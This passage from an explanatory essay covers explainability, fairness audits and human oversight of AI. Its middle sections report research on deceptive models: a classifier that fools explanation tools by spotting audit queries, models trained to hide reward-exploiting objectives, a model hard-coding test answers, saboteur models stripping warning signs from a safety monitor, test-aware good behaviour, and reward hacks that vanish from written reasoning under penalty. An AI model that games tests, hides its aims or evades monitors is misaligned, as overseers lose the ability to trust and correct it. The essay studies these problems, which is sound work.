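An explanation can show what the score depends on. In 2020 Rudin, Wang and Coker partly reconstructed COMPAS and argued that ProPublica had made wrong assumptions about how it used age. They concluded that COMPAS probably didn't depend on race except through age and criminal history. That is a good answer to the charge that the program treated otherwise identical people differently because of their race, but it doesn't change any figure in the table. Somebody still has to decide how much worse it is to detain a person who would have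 stayed out of trouble than to release one who wouldn't, and whether those mistakes may fall more heavily on one group.

### Why a clean explanation proves little

An auditor can't safely conclude that a model ignores race because an explanation never mentions it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in 2020 by building a classifier that fooled LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods query a model about invented people, many of whom look unlike anyone in the real data, so the classifier could usually tell invented people from real ones. It decided real cases by race alone and invented ones by a harmless feature, and the explanations mostly named the harmless feature.

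Popoola and Sheppard argue from results like this one that after-the-fact methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly, because without assumptions about causes, data about its decisions fit both fair and unfair reasoning. Their argument is convincing for an auditor who sees only what the owner chooses to show. An auditor who holds the model and can run experiments on real records is in a much stronger position, since the trick depends on the model detecting artificial records.

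They also describe an unfairness that figures on outcomes would miss. Two loan applicants are alike except that they belong to different groups, and both get the loan. However, the model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and income more heavily in favour of the other. Popoola and Sheppard's standard for fair reasoning is

P(E | x, a) = P(E | x, b)

where E is the explanation and x stands for the features that are relevant to the decision. People with the same relevant features should get the same explanations, whatever their group. The difference matters even while the outcomes are equal, because if both applicants' debts rise, one of them will be refused sooner. Checking for this requires explanations that are faithful, so the value is easiest to violate unnoticed in exactly the systems that are hardest to explain.

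### Pooling decisions from outside

Comparing groups requires data on many decisions, but each person usually knows only their own. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed "watchdog platforms" where people could share their decision records, while protecting their privacy, until there was enough evidence to reconstruct how the black box profiles people. In the 2019 version of their paper, they proposed that people also use the platforms to report whether the explanations they had received were understandable and useful.

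A campaign in Germany had already tried something similar with SCHUFA, the credit agency whose scoring later came before the EU's highest court. In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation asked people to request their records from SCHUFA and donate copies. Journalists at Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 of the copies. They found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them, and that different versions of the score could rate the same person quite differently.

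These findings are useful, and SCHUFA had not volunteered them. But the campaign couldn't reconstruct the formula, and the donors weren't typical of the population. People with a surprising score are more likely to donate it, so donated records can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

It is also hard to get enough donors from small groups. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from a minority and 20% of everybody else. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary statistical test, a platform needs roughly 290 applicants from each group. If the minority makes up 5% of donors, the platform needs about 5,800 donors. It must also ask them for their ethnicity, which people may not want to give. Even then, a gap would not show whether the lender had used ethnicity, income or something else, as in the city with ten postcodes.

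Outsiders learn much more if they can get the model itself. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an examination of a model the city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The journalists obtained the model through freedom of information requests, and the city accidentally released the training data. With both, they could change one characteristic of a person at a time and see how the score changed.

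The model gave higher risk scores to women, to parents and to people who spoke poor Dutch, among others. It was not much better than chance at finding people who had broken the rules. Rotterdam had stopped using it in 2021, after the city's audit office criticised it.

The argument about values was easier in Rotterdam than in the COMPAS case because the Rotterdam model barely worked, so it had little benefit that could justify treating people unequally. The investigation also depended on information requests that a public body had to answer but a private bank could have refused.

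### Goals that nobody wrote down

Developers of language models have a harder task than developers of scoring models, which have one known purpose, such as predicting missed payments. They train a language model to continue text and then reward the answers that people or other models rate highly. Some developers publish long documents about how the model should behave, but training rewards only what the graders notice. A model that gets high ratings for honest answers may have learned to be honest or to give answers that graders like, and the difference will affect its behavior only when a grader would prefer a false answer.

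To find out which goal a model has learned, developers conduct an alignment audit, an investigation of its tendencies and possible hidden aims. It is hard to know what an audit has missed, so in 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a test using a model whose hidden objective they had chosen themselves. They trained the model to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' faults, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

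Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. With only four teams, this is more a demonstration than a measurement, but it suggests that access matters a great deal, as it did in Rotterdam.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the game to AI investigators, which can play it repeatedly from the same starting point. One investigator used a tool that reads the model's features, patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular concept. It suspected from these features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model.

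Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that a single investigator identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. The success rate rose to 42% when another program ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings. A tool for reading internal features and a tool for searching the training data were both crucial. Anthropic had developed its investigators on the same game it used to test them, so they might do worse on a new one.

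### Why the tools worked in one game and not in others

In the later AuditBench tests, by contrast, tools that read a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. One likely reason is how Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the hidden behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues, and the others on conversations in which the model displayed it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to teach models not to confess.

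| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Success with ordinary chat | Average success with tools that read internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker method | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker method | 33.5% | 34.4% |

With the stronger method, these tools made the investigator's results worse by three or four percentage points on average. So they may have succeeded in the first game partly because the model was unusually easy to read. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how an unwanted goal would arise by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of model.

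Two of the models show how an explanation can help or fail. One gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, and in eight with a tool that listed internal features about regulation and government. However, it succeeded in 15 with the best prompting tools.

When another model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests. The tool gave a relevant clue by listing features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tried the test that would have exposed the cheating. The comparison with what developers want failed because the investigator didn't work out which value the model might be violating.

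### Audits before release

Anthropic has also tested the audits it carries out before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide the sabotage from an audit. Two other versions had no such training. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each of the five versions, and a human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results.

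The researcher classified all five correctly. For each of the three saboteurs, he put the chance that it was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and for each of the other two, below 50%. The automated auditor on its own identified only one of the saboteurs.

It failed when it condensed thousands of descriptions of individual conversations into a single report. Those descriptions had correctly identified the sabotage, but in the report these cases were lost among many examples of odd but less serious behaviour. The human found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An account of a system's overall behaviour can therefore be accurate on average and still omit the few cases that matter most. Researchers face the same risk when they merge many local rules into a short global set.

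The test was easy because the saboteurs misbehaved openly. In one conversation, a model that had to fix a crashing safety monitor removed the lists of warning signs that the monitor checked for. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler sabotage, or models that recognise an audit, would be harder to catch. But the two innocent models behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells, which made the automated auditor's job harder than usual.

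Some developers also use evidence from inside the model. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that several features that had grown stronger during training responded to scenarios that looked artificial. When researchers suppressed such features, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore partly depended on recognising that it was in a test, which researchers could hardly have learned from conversations alone.

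The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that during training the model sometimes worked out one answer to a mathematics problem but kept writing down another. In one example, the training data had marked the wrong answer as correct. Anthropic's researchers found that a feature they associate with panic and anxiety was active in such passages. The feature's name is an interpretation, so this is weak evidence about what went on in the model. But the mismatch between the two answers exposed a fault at the first of the four steps, since the developer had given the model the wrong target.

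### When developers penalise the explanation

The chain of thought is the easiest explanation to get from most language models. It is useful evidence about a model's aims as long as training doesn't give the model a reason to change what it writes there. An accident at Google shows what can happen when training does give it a reason.

The accident involved reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers penalise this, but in one small training run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the results. The model from that run was not part of any product.

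| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that training was going well. If the suspicious features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 open. By the end there were 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacks had fallen by only a tenth, while silent ones had quadrupled.

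The penalty is the most likely cause of this change in the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's finding that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning. However, two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is the right lesson, but it limits how developers can respond. A developer who sees a model plan a shortcut can repair the task or the grading, or penalise the shortcut itself, but should not penalise the model for writing the plan down. Otherwise repair, the fourth step of the chain, can destroy the evidence that the second step provides.

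The same thing can happen with simpler models. If a bank's engineers adjust a credit model until the SHAP values for a customer's address fall to zero, they may only have moved the address's influence to features correlated with it. The explanation would look better, but applicants from the same streets would still be refused.

### How much understanding to expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for studying models from the inside in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers grow these systems more than they build them, so nobody can predict from a model's design what it will tend to do. Behavioural tests can't rule out that a model is deceiving its testers. He hoped that interpretability would work like a brain scan and reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he feared that very powerful models might arrive first.

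Amodei compared inspecting a model's internals to using test data that developers keep apart from training. Developers would train a model by other means and use inspection only to check the result. The accident at Google supports this part of his argument because it shows what happens to a check once training acts on it.

Other researchers expected less. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability methods would not reliably find deceptive AI. They leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and finding no sign of deception does not show that there is none. Nanda still thought them worth having as one layer of defence among several. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more sceptical, arguing the same month that a system with so many interacting parts may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow, and that research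 should start from a model's overall behaviour and broad internal patterns instead of its smallest components.

The evidence since then mostly favours partial understanding. Tools that read a model's internals have found real faults, including some that did not show up in ordinary conversation, but they did worse than good prompting in AuditBench and did not help in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. Amodei could reasonably reply that the tools are new and that more capable AI investigators may make better use of them.

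An audit based on partial understanding can make a hidden fault less likely in a model that passes, but cannot rule one out. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The best tool in AuditBench had a success rate of 58%. If the audit finds that share of the faults, a model that passes has a 4.5% chance of having one, down from 10%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the tools succeeded in 22% of runs on average, which would lower the chance only to 8%.

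That justifies doing the audit, because a developer can try to repair each fault it finds, but it doesn't justify giving a model much more power because it passed. Better tools would improve these odds, but developers would still have to decide what to do about a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, one of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues implanted. Some people would call that a fault and others a virtue, and an audit can only show that the model does it.

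## Preserving human autonomy

The last aim on the 2018 list is to protect people's ability to decide for themselves. A language model that withholds information from users who might harm animals makes a decision for those users, whatever its developers intended.

Human autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act for reasons that are their own. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides it into competence, which covers abilities such as planning, memory and self-control, and authenticity, which means that the values behind a choice are the person's own and that others have not distorted them. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) also distinguishes global from local autonomy, so someone can lose control in one area of life and keep it in the rest. AI policies rarely go into this much detail, and they disagree about the risks to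 autonomy, as Prunkl notes in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022).

A bank's use of a credit model can affect the autonomy of both the applicant, who has to live with the decision and plan around it, and the loan officer, who has to make the decision after seeing the model's advice.

### Planning and speaking up

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its teachers, and the city fired some of them partly because of their scores. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to an explanation, whether or not they have a legal one.

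Her argument starts from an interest that she calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

- **Representation** is the ability to put one's interests and values to the people who make the rules.
- **Agency** is the ability to plan ahead and meet the rules, for example by gaining a qualification.
- **Accountability** is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected afterwards.

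On her account, an interest becomes a right if it is important and under threat, if the proposed protection is necessary, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. She thinks informed self-advocacy meets the importance condition in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the job market. It would be unfair to punish or exclude people under rules they had no chance to follow.

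The explanations Vredenburgh asks for differ from the counterfactuals in a refusal letter. People need to know the rules, both to plan and to object. To plan, they also need to know what generally causes people to meet the rules, such as which habits help borrowers repay, and to object they need to know the main reasons in favour of the rules. Evidence alone is often not enough for an objection. Kyle Behm's father, a retired lawyer, complained about the personality tests that had kept his son out of work. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known that a bad test result was grounds for a complaint.

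The Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, the system would calculate an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and the government would demand back benefits that the person had properly received while out of work. Once campaigners had published the method, people could see the mistake from the general rule, without an explanation of their own case.

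Cost is the most difficult part of the argument. A detailed explanation is hard to understand, a simple one may be wrong, and one tailored to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts who help people use it, much as caseworkers do in a welfare office. She says techniques for producing such descriptions from complex algorithms are already available and cheap. They are cheap, but the tests by Piaggesi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that they are accurate enough, since a surrogate model can predict most outputs while giving almost unrelated reasons for them.

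Her fallback for this problem is that an institution shouldn't use an opaque procedure at all for a high-stakes decision that distributes harms or things people are entitled to, if people can't find out how to meet the rules. This brings her close to Rudin's case for readable models, but on grounds of fairness instead of accuracy.

Not all philosophers accept the right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* distinguishes several meanings of the phrase and argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. Muralidharan and Savulescu deny that opening an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny is the best way to help people plan or contest decisions. Their objection does little to weaken Vredenburgh's position, because she asks for the rules and the reasons for them, not the inner workings. She also accepts that an explanation is useless without an appeals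 process, and that opening more routes to good jobs may sometimes help people more than advice on getting through a narrow one.

### A perfect system for government jobs

Most arguments for explanation assume that something may be wrong with the system. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) asks whether people would still need explanations if nothing were wrong. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that chooses people for all government jobs. It is fair, it selects better candidates than any person or other system could, and anyone it rejects can have a second review. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers in its questionnaire.

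A student who hopes to work for the government therefore can't tell whether to aim for high grades, spend a year abroad or stay in the student union. She also can't weigh that career against a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to give up for it. Vaassen concludes that opacity undermines her autonomy even though every decision about her will be correct.

He defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person can't grasp what causally explains its outcomes. A feature causally explains an outcome if changing that feature alone would change the outcome or its probability. By this definition, not understanding a system is the same as not knowing how to influence it, so a fairer or more accurate GOV-1 would not help the student.

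The definition also indicates how much the student needs to know. She can ignore an applicant's Twitter name if it raises the chance of a job by 0.02% for one small group, but she needs to know if nobody without a degree gets a job unless they pass two unusual tests. Vaassen therefore asks for patterns that hold across many applicants, which investigators can often find by testing inputs and outputs.

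European law mostly provides such information too late. The right that CK won and the right in Article 86 of the AI Act apply to decisions already made. Companies must describe the general logic of their automated decisions when they collect someone's data, but the student has already chosen her courses by the time she fills in the questionnaire.

Vaassen admits that publishing the criteria has drawbacks. If GOV-1 favours expensive private universities, rich families will benefit most from knowing it. If it favours debating experience, students may join debating clubs only to get a job, and membership will then be a weaker sign of who can argue well. And an institution limited to reasons the public understands might have to give up better ones that only experts can appreciate.

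The debating example raises another difficulty, which Vaassen doesn't pursue. A student who arranges her life around GOV-1's criteria gains competence, because she has more control over whether she gets the job, but software now influences which friends she makes and what she does in the evenings. If many employers used different criteria, she could look for one that wants what she already has to offer. When a single system decides who gets every job, an explanation gives her control over the outcome but makes her choices somewhat less authentic, and only a greater variety of employers would prevent that.

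### Whether people are any less opaque

Judges and interviewers can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque algorithms therefore apply a double standard. Much human judgement relies on hunches, and people often invent reasons afterwards. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and sincerely explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down.

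Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. Therefore the demand is a mistake.

Hill rejects the argument, and its second step does look weak. If hospitals and clinics had equally dirty water, that would be a reason to clean both.

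*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) disputes the first step. People who give reasons for a decision often feel bound by them and adjust their later behaviour to fit. A loan officer who tells an applicant that missed payments were the problem is under some pressure, from conscience and colleagues, to treat the next applicant with missed payments the same way. The stated reason becomes more accurate because the officer stated it, even if it began as a guess. LIME can produce the same sentence about a credit model, but producing it does not change the model. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than AI systems. How often it does is an empirical question, and an officer who forgets the reason he gave is no more predictable than before. A lender could create a similar commitment for its software by promising to honour the advice in its letters.

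The objection is even weaker against the arguments from autonomy, because neither treats machines as a special case. Vredenburgh's main example is Kafka's *The Trial*, where the opaque institution is a human bureaucracy. Vaassen's student would be no better off if a secretive committee replaced GOV-1. Vaassen adds that the reasons committee members give may not be what an applicant needs. If a committee tends to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names without realising it, its members' sincere reasons will leave out the pattern that matters most.

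The objection does identify a real limit, because a full account of a neural network would help an applicant no more than a full account of an interviewer's brain.

### Deciding with an AI's advice

*Autonomy by Design* is about professionals who, like the loan officer, use an AI's output as one input to their own decisions. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI advice threatens these professionals' competence, both immediately and over time, and can also change their values.

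The immediate threat is that AI systems rarely show signs that they are failing. A person can see that a shovel is broken. Radiographers learn to notice when a patient breathes during an MRI scan and spoils the image. Such signs prompt people to stop relying on a tool and start examining it. When an AI system fails without them, a doctor relying on it will sometimes act against their own aims and not notice.

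The threat to values is harder to detect. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that secretly favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards the model's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of mind can be authentic only if the person is able to notice it, because otherwise the person can't judge whether they agree with it. They admit that the evidence covers short periods, so the gradual drift in values that they fear is still a prediction.

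They make several proposals for design:

- **Warnings.** The system tells the user when a case is unlike its training data, or when there is a fact it can't take into account. The American system NarxCare, which predicts opioid addiction, counts painkillers that people buy for their pets. A note that a vet had written the prescription would give the doctor a reason to doubt the score.
- **Separate tasks.** The person does the whole task and doesn't just correct the AI. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, and the clinic followed up if either of them saw a problem. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists did, with less work.
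- **Practice.** Staff regularly do the task without AI, as pilots practise flying without automation.
- **Friction.** The interface slows people down at points where they should consider what they value.
- **Adaptation.** The system adjusts to the values of each user, so that users don't drift towards the system's values.

Explanation is not on this list. Buijsman and colleagues think good explanations would be valuable, but existing ones don't help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Most experiments on overreliance fit this view. The proposal for separate tasks has the best evidence, while the researchers say warnings and friction need more testing. Adaptation might backfire, because a system that always matches its user's values will seldom give the user a reason to reconsider them.

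### Effects that begin before there is an output

Some losses of autonomy happen long before there is an output to explain. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) looks for such losses at four stages of building a system: choosing what part of the world it should deal with, representing that part as data, training the model, and using its predictions. It gives developers 14 questions to answer. The table gives one effect from each stage, with invented examples from lending.

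| Stage | Possible effect on autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The system makes default choices for the user | An app preselects the largest loan on offer |
| Data | The possible outputs leave out options | The model returns only "approve" or "refuse", so the officer never considers a smaller loan |
| Model | Users get no explanation that they can respond to | The officer can't see that the model has ignored a recent pay rise |
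| Prediction | Predictions help to make themselves true | A refusal leads to missed bills, which lower the next score |

Only one of the 14 questions is about explanations of a system's outputs. The second row shows why this proportion is reasonable. Given a perfectly faithful explanation of a refusal, the officer would learn why the model's output was "refuse" rather than "approve", but not that a smaller loan was possible. To notice that, the officer needs lending experience or a colleague who asks about other options.

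The questions are a useful checklist, but the paper doesn't test them on a real system. Many of them also ask developers to judge their own work. A company whose income depends on keeping users in its app may not answer frankly when asked whether its default settings harm those users.

### Loss of skill

The most widely discussed evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

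| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, without it | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to about 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were all experienced, which makes the result more worrying.

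However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Detection aids usually help doctors find more adenomas, yet the last row of the table shows that doctors with the aid found fewer than they had before it was introduced. This suggests that the workload or the mix of patients accounts for part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the mark on the screen, a habit they could probably reverse more quickly than a loss of skill.

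The AI marked places on the screen without giving reasons, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would have helped. Other research has found that this depends on whether people get an explanation along with the AI's answer or instead of it.

Gajos and Mamykina tested this in 2022 with decisions about nutrition. People who saw a simulated AI's recommendation with an explanation made better choices than people without help, but learned nothing. The same was true when they had to make their own choice first. People who saw the explanation without a recommendation made better choices and also learned.

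Experiments with language models have had similar results. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school students (Bastani et al., 2025), those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without one, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results.

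In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than people who had it write the code. The researchers didn't assign people to these ways of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

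Buijsman and colleagues cite a related result by Darvishi and colleagues. Students who had used AI prompts to review each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were gone.

Losing a skill matters only if people still need it. Few people regret the decline of mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. Doctors who rely on AI to find growths may still have to find them unaided when the system is down, and somebody has to notice if it starts to miss them.

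### What the law expects of a human overseer

The main rule on human oversight in the EU is Article 14 of the AI Act. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever tools are available;
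- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU postponed these duties, among others, in July 2026. Explanations are one of the tools overseers can use to interpret an output.

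Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can do what such rules expect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. People are generally poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases. Explanations have not reliably changed this. Green argues that oversight rules therefore fail to help and also do harm, because they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and let them blame the employee who approved the output.

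Working conditions make the task harder still, because they can leave people too little time for any explanation to make much difference. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person only rubber-stamps the computer's decisions. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need about 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately, which is too slow to prevent most accidents.

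Overseers may also have good reason not to override a system. Doctors have the power to override NarxCare, as Article 14 would require, but those who prescribe more opioids than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences.

Article 14 is better than many of the rules Green criticises, since it mentions overreliance and puts duties on the provider as well as the overseer. But it doesn't require evidence that the person overseeing a system catches its mistakes, and neither article sets a minimum time for each decision. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and would then let the public review the agency's justification. A hospital could produce such evidence by mixing known errors into an overseer's work and counting how many they find.

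### Evidence without a recommendation

If people stop thinking once they see an answer, a system could leave the answer out. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person suggests a possible decision, and the system lays out the evidence for and against it without recommending a decision itself. The person can then ask about other options.

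One way to produce the evidence is to calculate the weight of each fact e for a hypothesis h:

weight(h : e) = log₂ [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Each point doubles or halves the odds that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a loan officer is considering whether an applicant will repay, and the system has these figures for past borrowers:

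| Fact about the applicant | Share of repayers with this fact | Share of defaulters with it | Weight for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five years in job | 60% | 30% | +1 |
| Few other debts | 50% | 25% | +1 |
| Missed a payment last year | 10% | 40% | −2 |

If the facts are independent of each other, their weights add up to zero, so the applicant is as likely to repay as the average borrower. But the officer may know that the applicant missed the payment during a stay in hospital. If the officer disregards the missed payment, the total rises to +2, which makes the odds of repayment four times as high. A system that only output "refuse" would have given the officer no way to use this knowledge.

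Le, Miller and colleagues tested the approach in 2024 with people judging house prices. Those who received evidence for and against each option were more accurate than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. These results are encouraging and agree with what Gajos and Mamykina found about learning. But judging house prices in an experiment is very different from diagnosing patients during a busy shift, when a doctor may not have time to examine several options.

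The approach also has limits that such experiments don't test. People may ask only about the option they already favour. The system still chooses which facts to show, and a biased selection can steer people as the biased writing assistant did. And if the AI is much better than the person at making the decision, hiding its answer will lead to worse decisions, which a cancer patient might reasonably resent.

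### The dispute of November 2026

That last problem is now part of a public debate about much larger decisions. On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI can prevent deaths better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even wrong.

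Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither Wang nor Altman had named Anthropic.

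Amodei replied the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that a society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. He said the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its story. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

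Judging by the quotes alone, the executives disagree less than the headlines suggest, since none of them publicly supports letting AI govern. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible and resembles the one between global and local autonomy. For example, someone who lets a car drive itself still chooses where to go. But many decisions fall between governing and completing a task. An AI that decides which patients get a scarce treatment is completing a task for the hospital, and from the patients' point of view it is also exercising power over them.

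### When the system reasons better than its overseer

Human oversight becomes harder to defend on grounds of accuracy as AI systems improve. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 9,900 right. A human overseer catches half of its mistakes, but also overrules 5% of its right answers. The overseer corrects 50 decisions and spoils 495, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 94.6%. The overseer is worth having only if each mistake they prevent is, on average, about ten times as serious as each one they cause. That could well be true of launching a weapon, but probably not of sorting insurance claims.

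Explanations could improve this trade if they helped the overseer tell good reasons from bad ones. An overseer who wrongly overruled only one right answer in 200 would correct and spoil almost equal numbers of decisions. Explanations are most likely to help this much when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with the highlighted paths through large mazes. They are least likely to do so for predictions about a person or an economy, where even a complete explanation may be too long to follow or may depend on patterns that no expert recognises. An AI that skilled could also argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

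The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that this will become normal. In remarks that Castro quotes, Harari says that within 5 to 20 years people may "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. They would still vote and sign documents, but they would no longer understand their options.

Even then, people could keep control over their goals, which doesn't require reasoning better than the machine. A patient doesn't need to follow an AI's analysis of a tumour to choose between a treatment that offers two more years with severe side effects and one that offers a single good year. She needs a true explanation of the probable consequences of each choice for her, including options the system would not have picked. The system's inner logic matters to her only if it makes that explanation false.

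She can't check those forecasts herself, and if the system skewed them towards one treatment, she would be no more likely to notice than the people who wrote with a biased assistant. Someone else would have to compare its past forecasts with earlier patients' outcomes, or put the same question to a system that another developer had trained on different data. Her choice would depend on people and institutions she will probably never deal with, much as a patient today depends on the regulators who approved a drug.

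## How the aims conflict, and when other means serve them better

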